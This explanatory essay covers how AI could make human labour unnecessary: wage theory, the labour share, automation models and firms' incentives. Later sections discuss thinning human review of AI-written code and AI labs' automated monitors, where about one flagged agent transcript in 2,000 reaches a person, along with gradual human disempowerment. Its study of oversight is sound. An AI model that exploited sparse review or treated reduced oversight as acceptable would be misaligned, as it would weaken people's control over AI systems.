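# AI and the end of the need for human labour: the economics, the evidence and the risk of human disempowerment

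## What would it mean for human labour to become unnecessary?

Human labour would be unnecessary if an economy could keep producing what it produces now, and keep growing, without people working. No economy has ever been able to do this. Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers take the prospect seriously because AI systems now do work that until recently only people could do. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) lists data analysis, customer service, translation, software development and document review among the activities that AI can perform partly or wholly. The end point of this development would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power.

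Human labour would be unnecessary if the economy could run without it. People might still work because they liked to, or because customers preferred to deal with a person. The change would give free time to people with a secure income from another source, but those who live on wages would lose the means to live. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people whose work nobody needs would also slowly lose their say in the economy, the culture and the state.

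### Four claims about AI and work

Arguments about AI and jobs often treat four claims as one: that AI can do a task, that using AI for it is cheaper, that workers lose jobs or pay, and that people lose influence. Each of the first three can be true while the next is false. The following example from customer support uses invented figures.

A job is made up of tasks, or units of work. A customer support agent, for example, looks up orders, explains bills, approves refunds and calms customers whose parcels never came. Automation means that a machine does a task a person used to do, and it usually takes over some tasks before it takes over whole jobs. Even if an AI system can answer questions about deliveries as well as a trained agent, it may cost more than the agent, because the company has to connect it to its order records, pay for the computing and cover the cost of wrong answers. If one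 reply in fifty promises a refund that the company does not owe, someone may have to read all fifty carefully before they go out, which can take nearly as long as writing them.

How much checking the company pays for depends on whether its staff are in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop must approve or correct the machine's output before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can intervene. When the human is out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

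Suppose that errors become rare and the system handles a delivery question for a tenth of what an agent costs. The agents may still keep their jobs. A company that used to answer the telephone from nine to five can now offer help at any hour, and the extra customers bring more disputes that the system cannot settle. Agents who used to give out delivery dates now spend the day on those disputes, with the customer's history and a draft reply already on the screen. Economists call this augmentation, which means that the machine makes a person more productive at work the person still does.

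Whether the agents do so well depends largely on how much more support customers want once it is cheap. If they want no more than before, the company needs fewer agents. This is displacement, in which workers lose tasks, jobs or job openings to machines. Displacement can be hard to see, because a company can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone, by not replacing agents who leave. The person who loses out is then the school-leaver it would have hired next year. Displacement does not necessarily lead to lasting unemployment, since that school-leaver may find other work.

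Even severe displacement in one occupation would leave people's influence largely unchanged. If AI replaced customer support agents, for example, they could still vote, companies would still need other workers, and governments would still need the taxes those workers pay. People in general would lose influence only if most of them, in most occupations, became dispensable and their votes and ownership failed to make up for it.

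The claims do not have to come true in order. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop training staff for work they expect machines to take over, and individuals stop learning it. A would-be support manager could lose a career this way before any system could do the job, and the shortage of trained people would then give companies another reason to buy the system.

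Many published estimates cover only an occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up. Exposure does not measure job losses. If AI could speed up four-fifths of an occupation's tasks, its exposure would be the same whether employers cut most of the staff or hired more.

### What sets a worker's pay

Economics links tasks to wages through the marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input, such as one more worker. In competitive markets, a worker's marginal product sets the wage. Suppose nine support agents keep customers worth £9,000 a week who would otherwise leave, and a tenth agent raises that to £9,700. The tenth agent's marginal product is £700 a week, so the company gains by hiring that agent only if the wage is below £700. If the agents are interchangeable, none of the ten can hold out for more than £700, even though they bring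 in £970 each on average, because the company could let any one of them go and lose only £700. A wage far below £700 would not last either, because rival companies would profit by hiring the agents away.

Effort and merit affect pay only to the extent that they change what one more worker adds. The tenth agent may add less than the first even if she works as hard and is as patient with angry callers. A machine can also raise or lower her pay without any change in her effort or skill. It is a substitute if it does her work for her. If an AI system does everything she does for £200 a week, the company has no reason to pay her more than £200, however good she is. A machine is a complement if it makes her work more valuable. Software that finds the customer's record and drafts a reply might let a tenth agent save £1,000 of custom a week instead of £700, and competition for agents could then push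 the wage up.

The same AI system can be a substitute for workers who answer routine questions and a complement to those who settle disputes. Zeytoon-Nejad suggests that in many occupations, workers who don't use AI may face a greater threat from workers who do than from AI itself. That is plausible as long as a person using AI does better than AI alone, but skill in using AI stops protecting workers once they add nothing to what it can do without them.

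Real labour markets depart from the simple model. Some have few employers, and minimum wages and union contracts can keep pay away from the marginal product for a long time. But a union's strength depends on its threat to withdraw work that the company needs. Kulveit and colleagues count strikes among the ways people deliberately steer the economy, and they expect unions to lose leverage once employers can use AI instead.

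### How much of national income goes to workers

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for working. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP) and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. They put consumer spending at around 70 per cent of GDP. A commuter buys coffee with her wages, and the farmers, drivers and baristas who supply it also work for wages. People thus supply most of the work and, through their wages, most of the demand. If AI did the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and they would lose much of the purchasing power that now shapes what companies make.

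Official statistics make the 60 per cent look less stable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 5 November, put the US labour share at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, a preliminary figure and the lowest since the series began in 1947. The series covers only nonfarm business, which is about 76 per cent of GDP and excludes government, nonprofit institutions and households, so its figure is not directly comparable with the 60 per cent. A broader measure has also fallen. Pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, down from a peak of about 58 per cent in 1970, according to Commerce Department data reported in the Hindustan Times article *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*.

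Labour's share of income has been declining since the 1970s, so AI cannot have started the decline. Long before chatbots, economists attributed it to cheaper computing, imports from countries such as China, the rise of very large and productive firms, and weaker unions. The steep part of the recent fall has coincided with a boom in corporate profits, which reached a record 13.2 per cent of domestic income, up from an average of 9 per cent in the year before the pandemic. AI may have contributed to that, but the labour share alone is not enough to tell how much.

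Workers' share of output can also fall while their pay rises. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours worked in nonfarm business rose 0.2 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and hourly compensation rose 1.0 per cent after inflation. Output per hour rose 2.1 per cent over the same period, and workers' share of output fell.

### From Ricardo's machine to AI

The English economist David Ricardo long believed that labour-saving machinery was good for everyone, apart from the trouble of moving from one trade to another. He reasoned that if a machine quadrupled the output of stockings and demand only doubled, some stocking workers would lose their jobs, but the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owners would use it to hire people for something else. He retracted this view in 1821 in a new chapter on machinery in the third edition of *On The Principles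 of Political Economy and Taxation*, using a numerical example to explain why.

A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on a year's wages. His workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 in profit. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is no poorer. But after he takes his usual £2,000 out of the goods, he has only £5,500 left for the next year's wages. With the machine, the smaller workforce produces £7,500 of goods a year, enough to replace the wages and yield the same £2,000. He has no reason to return to the old method, and he now pays less than half as much in wages.

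Ricardo concluded that replacing labour with machinery is "often very injurious" to the labouring class and could make part of the population "redundant". He wrote that he had been wrong to assume that whenever owners' income grew, the total income that supports workers must also grow. The historian Yuval Noah Harari's more recent term "useless class" expresses a similar idea to Ricardo's "redundant" population.

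Ricardo did not want to discourage machines. His example assumed a sudden invention, but he thought that in practice improvements came gradually and owners paid for them largely out of new savings. Cheaper goods would let owners save more, and the savings would in time employ more people. If a country resisted machinery, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. Capital that stayed would always create some demand for labour, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". That was a safe premise in 1821, but if machines can build and run other machines, capital that stays at home need not create any demand for labour.

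The usual name for the problem, technological unemployment, comes from John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He defined it as unemployment that arises when people discover ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected the new uses to catch up, so he called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high, and he proposed a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work. He dreaded the leisure this would bring, because he thought most people had no training for it. He says very little about how people without work would get an income, and he doesn't consider a case like Ricardo's, in which a capitalist's profit holds steady while his wage bill collapses.

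Both men counted on new uses for labour, and so far these have appeared. Many of the people whom machines displaced from farms and factories moved into offices and services. Those who think AI is different argue that it leaves displaced workers no new kind of work to move into. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 2018 that earlier technologies mostly automated narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones, while AI could compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to know which calculation the problem needs. AI systems can increasingly do both. Zeytoon-Nejad similarly writes that machines used to substitute for physical effort and complement thinking, but AI increasingly substitutes for the thinking, which is why he calls it "synthetic labor". AI can also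 work without tiring, and its owners can copy it almost instantly, whereas a human expert takes years to train.

AI differs from the loom or the washing machine in the range of tasks within its reach. That does not mean AI will be the cheaper choice in every use, or that wages will fall. The record so far also supports the sceptics. Keynes thought in 1930 that farming, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of the human effort they then took, and people did not run out of things to do. In US nonfarm business, total hours worked have grown by 0.4 per cent a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But that record comes mostly from machines that each did a few things, so it is weak evidence about a machine that can do most things. More depends on which new tasks appear as AI takes over the old ones, and on whether people can do them better or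 more cheaply than AI can. Keynes relied on new uses for labour eventually catching up with labour-saving methods, which will not happen if AI systems learn each new task as fast as people do.

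## Why would a firm replace a worker with AI?

A firm can save money by replacing a worker with AI if the AI's total cost for the same work is lower than the worker's. The AI's cost includes running the system, integrating it with the firm's software and routines, paying someone to review its output, and the expected loss from errors the reviewer misses. The worker's cost is the wage plus the expected loss from the worker's own errors. An expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by what one error costs.

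The following invented figures are for a task that takes an employee 30 minutes.

| Cost per task | Worker | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $20 | |
| Running the system | | $2 |
| Integration | | $1 |
| Review | | $4 |
| Expected loss at $200 per error | $2 (1% errors) | $4 (2% errors) |
| Total at $200 per error | $22 | $11 |
| Total at $5,000 per error | $70 | $107 |

When an error costs $200, AI halves the cost of the task, and the employee could match that cost only by accepting $9 for the half hour instead of $20. When an error costs $5,000, the firm keeps the employee, even though the AI is just as good at the task as in the first case. The two options cost the same at $1,300 per error, because AI saves $13 before errors and makes one more error in every hundred tasks. The cost of review also matters, and at some point checking the AI's work costs more than it saves.

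AI is already so cheap to run that running cost alone rarely determines whether a firm replaces a worker. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 82.5 per cent accuracy at an average cost of less than $0.25 per task, a fraction of what people on online platforms would typically earn for an equivalent workload. A smaller model reached 78 per cent for three cents. But if a firm used the better models' answers unchecked, 17.5 per cent of them would be wrong. At $200 per error, that would cost the firm $35 per task, more than the employee's wage and errors combined. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI on long office tasks, found that the models were much cheaper and faster than junior human workers but did lower-quality work.

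Companies that buy AI seem to care more about what it can do than about its price. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which uses data from the AI company Anthropic's own business customers, tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs cost over 50 per cent more to run than sales tasks, yet customers used AI for them far more. These prices leave out integration and review, so the finding does not show that cost in general is unimportant. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) suggests that fixed budgets for AI will matter less once AI does work that earns revenue. In the example where each error costs $5,000, a firm should be willing to pay another $10 per task for a model that makes half as many errors, because fewer errors would save it $50 per task.

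### What AI could do and what firms adopt

A firm may leave a task to people long after AI becomes able to do it. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, treats the share of tasks AI could do as an upper limit on the share firms have actually automated, which rises towards it. The cost of replacing a unit of labour includes deployment, monitoring and maintenance, and it falls as AI improves. Once that cost has fallen to the level of the wage, firms have a reason to automate faster, but they still close the gap between the two shares gradually. Song uses this distinction in a Marxian model in which only human labour creates value, but the distinction does not depend on that assumption.

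*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates that firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks accounting for only about 11 per cent of the pay for work exposed to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. This is partly because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. A firm may therefore do better by automating the easy cases and paying a person to handle the rest than by buying a system good enough to handle everything. The share would be considerably larger if language models were included, and it would also rise if more firms could rent AI as a service instead of building their own.

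Replacing a worker takes time to organise, even when it is worthwhile. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), an economics newsletter essay, gives the example of a hospital, which cannot replace its nurses during a mid-year budget review.

The price of AI also depends on who makes it and who sells it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models AI as a product made by engineers and other skilled workers whom the rest of the economy also wants. In this model, nobody produces AI until its productivity passes a threshold. Firms then replace workers gradually, and AI takes over all the work it can do in making final goods only after its productivity passes a second threshold. If a single company controlled the supply of AI, it would charge more than competing suppliers would. Adoption would be slower and fewer workers would be displaced,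 but the economy would also produce less.

### Why firms adopt when they would rather not

A manager who knows that AI is cheaper may still want to keep the staff. Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that make keeping them difficult, each of which affects part of the cost comparison.

One reason is competition. If a rival does the $22 task for $11 and passes some of the saving on to customers, a firm that keeps its employees has to accept lower profits or lose business. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to reach management, as AI eventually makes better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would then fall behind those that give it up. This depends on AI's decisions being better. A firm that automates the task with $5,000 errors loses $37 each time, which puts it at a disadvantage against rivals that keep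 their employees on that task.

AI is also easier to expand than a workforce, since a firm can copy it instead of training more people. The more the firm uses the system, the less integration costs per task. A $100,000 integration project adds $1 to the cost of each task over 100,000 tasks, and 10 cents over a million. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer companies that can grow without hiring.

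Regulation adds to the cost of employing people, because employers have to comply with minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions. Kulveit and colleagues, writing in January 2025, found few equivalent costs for AI. A 10 per cent payroll contribution, for instance, would add $2 to the cost of the employee in the example and nothing to the cost of the AI. Public pressure to treat workers better may have a similar effect. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research in which Boshuo Li and colleagues found that firms under scrutiny over labour issues invested in AI automation but not in other kinds of information technology.

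The fourth pressure is the anticipatory disinvestment described earlier, which leaves fewer trained people. Those who remain can ask for more money, and less experienced recruits make more mistakes. Both make employing people more expensive, even if AI has not improved. Higher pay could draw people back into training, but a student who expects the job to disappear within a few years has little reason to start.

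### What automation does to the demand for labour

When many firms replace workers, the effect on labour as a whole depends on what happens to output and whether new work appears. The standard way to analyse this is the task model of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In this model, production consists of many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. Firms use a machine for any task it can do more cheaply than a person.

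Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish several effects. The displacement effect is that automation takes tasks away from workers. The productivity effect is that automation makes production cheaper, so the economy produces more and needs more labour for the tasks people still do. Finally, the economy creates new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, and these always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share.

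*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) gives a simple version of the model in which these effects can be calculated. Every task receives an equal share of spending, so workers' share of income equals their share of tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks and people do 60 of them. If AI takes over three, the labour share falls from 60 to 57 per cent. If the change raises output by 10 per cent, workers' total pay still rises by 4.5 per cent, because 57 per cent of 110 is more than 60 per cent of 100. If output rises by only 2 per cent, total pay falls by about 3 per cent. Workers as a group break even when output grows by a little over 5 per cent. If output does not grow, people would need seven or eight new tasks to bring the labour share back to 60 per cent.

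Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for automation that displaces workers without making production much cheaper. A firm has no reason to avoid it. If the AI in the first example cost $21.50 per task instead of $11, the firm would still save 50 cents by using it, and the employee would still lose $20 in pay. Mediocre AI can be worse for workers than excellent AI because it replaces the same labour but adds less to output.

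Cash machines had a strong productivity effect. According to Economic Forces, the number of bank tellers rose after their introduction because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The tellers moved from handing out cash to customer service and sales. But this is only one occupation, and the wider record is less encouraging. From US industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had accelerated, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks and productivity gains had both weakened. Their study predates today's AI, so it can't show whether AI will follow the same pattern, but it suggests that the creation of new work was already slowing before AI could compete for it.

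### When layoffs cost firms their customers

A worker's wage is a cost to the firm that pays it, but the worker spends it on what other firms sell. If many firms lay off staff at the same time, they may all lose sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use a model to ask whether firms that foresee this would hold back from layoffs.

The model has one industry of identical firms, and each firm decides once how many of its tasks to automate. Each automated task eliminates one worker's job, and each is harder to integrate than the one before. Workers spend part of their income on the industry's product, while owners buy none of it. Wages are fixed.

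Their illustrative figures can be applied to a wage of $20 per task. AI does the task for $6, so the firm saves $14 before the cost of integration. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost wage through a new job or benefits and is left $14 short. The worker would have spent half of that on the industry's product, so the industry loses $7 in sales. If seven firms share the market equally, the firm that automated the task loses only $1 of this, and its rivals lose the other $6.

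The firm therefore keeps automating until the next task would cost $13 to integrate, which in this example happens at 65 per cent of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $7 and stop at 35 per cent. Averaged over all its tasks, each firm would then earn about $1.23 more per task than if nobody had automated, compared with only 33 cents more at 65 per cent.

Firms could not solve this problem by agreeing to automate less. Automating 65 per cent is the best choice for each firm whatever the others do, so any firm that promised to stop at 35 per cent would profit by breaking its promise. More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm then bears a smaller part of the loss it causes, whereas a monopolist would bear all of it and stop at 35 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that falling wages would not solve the problem either. They propose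 a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes rivals, which would be $6 in this example.

The damage in the model is milder than the word "trap" suggests. In the basic version, the industry makes and sells the same quantity of goods however much it automates, so lower spending only reduces the price, which benefits anyone who still has an income. If integration cost nothing, firms would automate everything. They would be worse off than with no automation only if each automated task cost the industry more in lost sales than it saved in wages. That becomes less likely as AI gets cheaper, because the saving grows while the lost sales stay the same.

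The main objection to such models is that the money firms save on wages goes to someone else, because every dollar of output is someone's income. A few days before Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas published, Economic Forces made this argument in response to a widely read scenario by the firm Citrini Research, in which AI layoffs cause an economic crisis by 2028. If workers' share of income fell from 56 to 46 per cent, owners would receive the difference. They would spend some of it and save the rest, and their savings would fund investment, for example in data centres. Lower prices would also let customers buy more. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Smith (2026) likewise thinks AI might take people's jobs but probably won't crash the economy.

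Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider what happens if owners spend part of their profits on the industry's product. If owners spent half their profits this way, firms in the example would automate about 61 per cent of their tasks instead of 65, still far more than 35. The calculation includes owners' consumption but not their investment, so it answers only part of the objection.

The objection is also incomplete, because income equals spending in a slump as well as in a boom. Firms will not invest owners' savings in new capacity if they expect weak sales. Fornaro and Wolf show how this could happen in a model where workers spend more of their income than owners do, and where AI raises the share of tasks done by machines from 40 to 43 per cent. This increases what the economy could produce by 10 per cent. If the central bank does not change the real interest rate (the rate after inflation),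 spending falls and actual output drops to about 7 per cent below its starting level. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, output rises by the full 10 per cent, and workers eventually consume more than before.

In this account, layoffs lead to a slump only if the government and the central bank fail to prevent one, and preventing one may be hard. Fornaro and Wolf expect inflation at first. Keeping everyone employed requires real wages to fall, and when employers are slow to change money wages, prices have to rise for that to happen. Later, spending may be so weak that even an interest rate of zero is too high. They recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes as a supplement, and they stress that they are not predicting a slump.

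In the model in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), rapid AI adoption with no policy response reduces consumption by 5 to 12 per cent over ten years. The reduction is modest if adoption is gradual, layoffs have little effect on further spending, and the model leaves out high earners' share of total consumption.

Workers can also do badly without a slump. Fortune (2026), discussing the Citrini scenario, describes the "Engels' pause" of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs, and they acknowledge that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale. US profits have so far risen instead, to the record share of income described earlier.

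## Will people be kept in the loop?

Supervising AI costs money, so a firm that compares the cost of a worker with the cost of AI will also ask whether the person who checks the AI is worth paying. This weakens the common reassurance that people will move from doing work to supervising it, with accountants checking accounts that AI has prepared, for example, and programmers reading code instead of writing it.

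### When review pays for itself

Review pays if the losses it prevents are larger than what it costs:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review and delay

Suppose an error costs the firm $200, a reviewer catches half of all errors, and each review costs $4. The reviewer then saves the firm an average of $100 for every error the AI makes, so review pays only while the AI errs in more than 4 per cent of tasks. If an error costs $20,000, the threshold is 0.04 per cent, or one task in 2,500.

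As AI becomes more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to catch. If 1 per cent of tasks contain an error, each error costs $200 and reviewers catch half of them, a $4 review prevents an average of only $1 in losses. A firm might still review the riskiest cases. If it could identify a tenth of its tasks that contained 80 per cent of the errors, the error rate among those tasks would be 8 per cent, and reviewing them would save more than it cost. The firm would then need only about a tenth as many reviewers.

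Faster AI makes waiting for a person more expensive. An AI system may finish a task in a minute, but the firm gains little from that speed if the result waits until the next morning for approval. If the wait costs the firm $6 on top of the $4 for the review, review saves money only when the AI gets more than 10 per cent of tasks wrong.

Reviewers may also trust the AI too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. If a reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors instead of half, the threshold rises from 4 to 20 per cent. Better AI can make this problem worse, because it is hard to stay suspicious of a system that is nearly always right. At an error rate of 1 per cent, someone who checks 50 tasks a day will come across one error every two days on average.

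High stakes keep people in the loop for longer, but only if the firm bears the loss. Suppose an error costs a customer $20,000 but costs the firm only $200 in lost business. The firm will stop reviewing when the error rate falls below 4 per cent, even though review would save the customer more than it costs until the rate falls below 0.04 per cent. If the law made the firm cover the customer's whole loss, the firm would have a reason to keep its reviewers.

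Human reviewers also compete with automated ones. If a second AI system catches half of the errors before a person looks, and the person catches half of the rest, the $4 human review is worth its cost only if the first system errs in more than 8 per cent of tasks.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Reviewers can overrule correct answers as well as remove errors, which the condition above doesn't take into account. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

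People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make its results worse. In one study, people classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy and an AI system managed 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

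A firm that employed people to spot fake reviews would therefore gain 14 percentage points of accuracy by giving them the AI, but a firm that already used the AI alone would lose 4 points by adding people, and would also have to pay them.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in these experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, which is how a human in the loop usually works. Explaining the advice, or showing how confident the AI was, made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance, so the averages are weak evidence about teams organised that way. Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options, but the gain in creative tasks was too uncertain to rule out zero. The experiments are also dated, because AI has improved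 a great deal since 2023, and more tasks probably now resemble the hotel reviews than the birds.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that human judgement still adds something to research, though less than it did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the company's researchers with its Claude models. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had steered a work session in an unhelpful direction, and asked the models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged whose idea was better. It preferred the idea from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's in 51 per cent of cases, and the idea from an April 2026 model in 64 per cent. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' ideas only about 20 per cent of the time. Researchers would therefore do best to use a model's idea only when their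 own is poor, but they have to judge this without knowing how the session will end.

For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with their own computers. The amateurs were especially good at deciding which program to trust in which position. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and partnerships between people and computers may last longer in work where people disagree about what a good result is.

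### When AI writes more than people can read

Software companies keep unusually good records of how people review AI's work. Programmers propose changes to a shared program by submitting pull requests, which colleagues can discuss and approve before the changes take effect. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. After ten months the company was close to the goal and, based on its own labels, attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI.

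The number of pull requests grew to about three times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

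A silent approval could mean that the reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong, or barely looked. The quality figures fit either explanation. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The company may have been right to spend less on review. However, He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

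Review became thinner because there was much more code to read, not because reviewers let AI-written code through unchecked. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to completion. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what its developers could spend on it, so other firms may see smaller changes.

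Other evidence points to the same bottleneck. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the software vendor Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, but review time rose by 91 per cent and the number of bugs by 9 per cent. The figures come from a vendor and do not show that AI caused the differences.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, also show gaps in review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most proposed changes written jointly by a person and AI received no explicit review before they were closed. Developers who owned little of a project's code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes that people wrote alone.

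*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source projects run by AI developers and other organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For pull requests that showed signs of AI use, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that it comes from a few people who submit many changes.

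Reviewers themselves increasingly depend on AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of the developers surveyed had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25 per cent had used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Most also checked whether the AI's comments were valid. Using AI makes review faster, but a person who reads only the parts it singles out is unlikely to find a problem it missed.

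### Could checking become the scarce human skill?

If people can't check everything AI produces, those who can check it well might become more valuable. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that people's capacity to verify that AI has done what they wanted will become the main limit on economic growth. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on people's time and experience and sometimes on waiting to see what happens.

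A person can judge a picture or a short piece of code in seconds, and Catalini and colleagues think this is why AI products that make such things spread first. An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps by itself. If one spends a week reorganising a company's suppliers, a person might need days to judge the result, and some mistakes might not show for a year. Firms may then find it profitable to use the work unchecked, especially if other people would bear part of the losses from a failure.

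Catalini and colleagues call the present arrangement, with a human in the loop, "dynamically unstable". People learn to judge work by first doing it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs will have fewer experts later. Experienced staff also help to replace themselves when they record their judgements as data for training AI. A firm could use AI to check AI instead, but the two systems may share blind spots, and the firm would then be confident without good reason.

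The argument is most convincing for work that is hard to test, such as a business strategy whose results take years to appear. When work is easy to test, the cost of checking it can fall along with the cost of doing it. For example, Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. People would still have had to find the other two-thirds.

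Scarcity alone would not make verifiers well paid or numerous either. Reviewers were scarce at the company that He and colleagues studied, and it responded largely by having people review a smaller share of the code. Firms will pay verifiers high wages only if going without them would cost more. Catalini and colleagues accept that firms may choose to go without verifiers, so they want liability rules that make firms pay for the harm their AI causes. They also want public investment in verification tools and in training people to use them.

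### How AI companies supervise their own AI

The companies that build AI use it heavily in their own work, so they may show early how supervision will change. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By comparison, Fortune (2026) reported in January that a study in *Science* had found that AI wrote about 29 per cent of Python functions from the US on the code-hosting site GitHub.

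Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. It expects that once Claude's code is as good as its engineers' code, they will stop writing code and only review it. Many of its staff think Claude's code is already roughly that good.

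Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. "Leads" means that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any area it measured.

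About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. A separate system looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a person. Staff also supervise agents in their own projects, so these reviews are only part of the human attention that the agents get.

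People intervene more often in long tasks at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People intervened at least once in over half of those that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the previous six months. The figure does not show how many would have failed without intervention. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour.

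The laboratories reported all of these figures themselves. A Claude model judged whether Claude's suggestions were better than the researchers', and OpenAI used an AI system to decide whether its agents had succeeded. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

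### What the law requires

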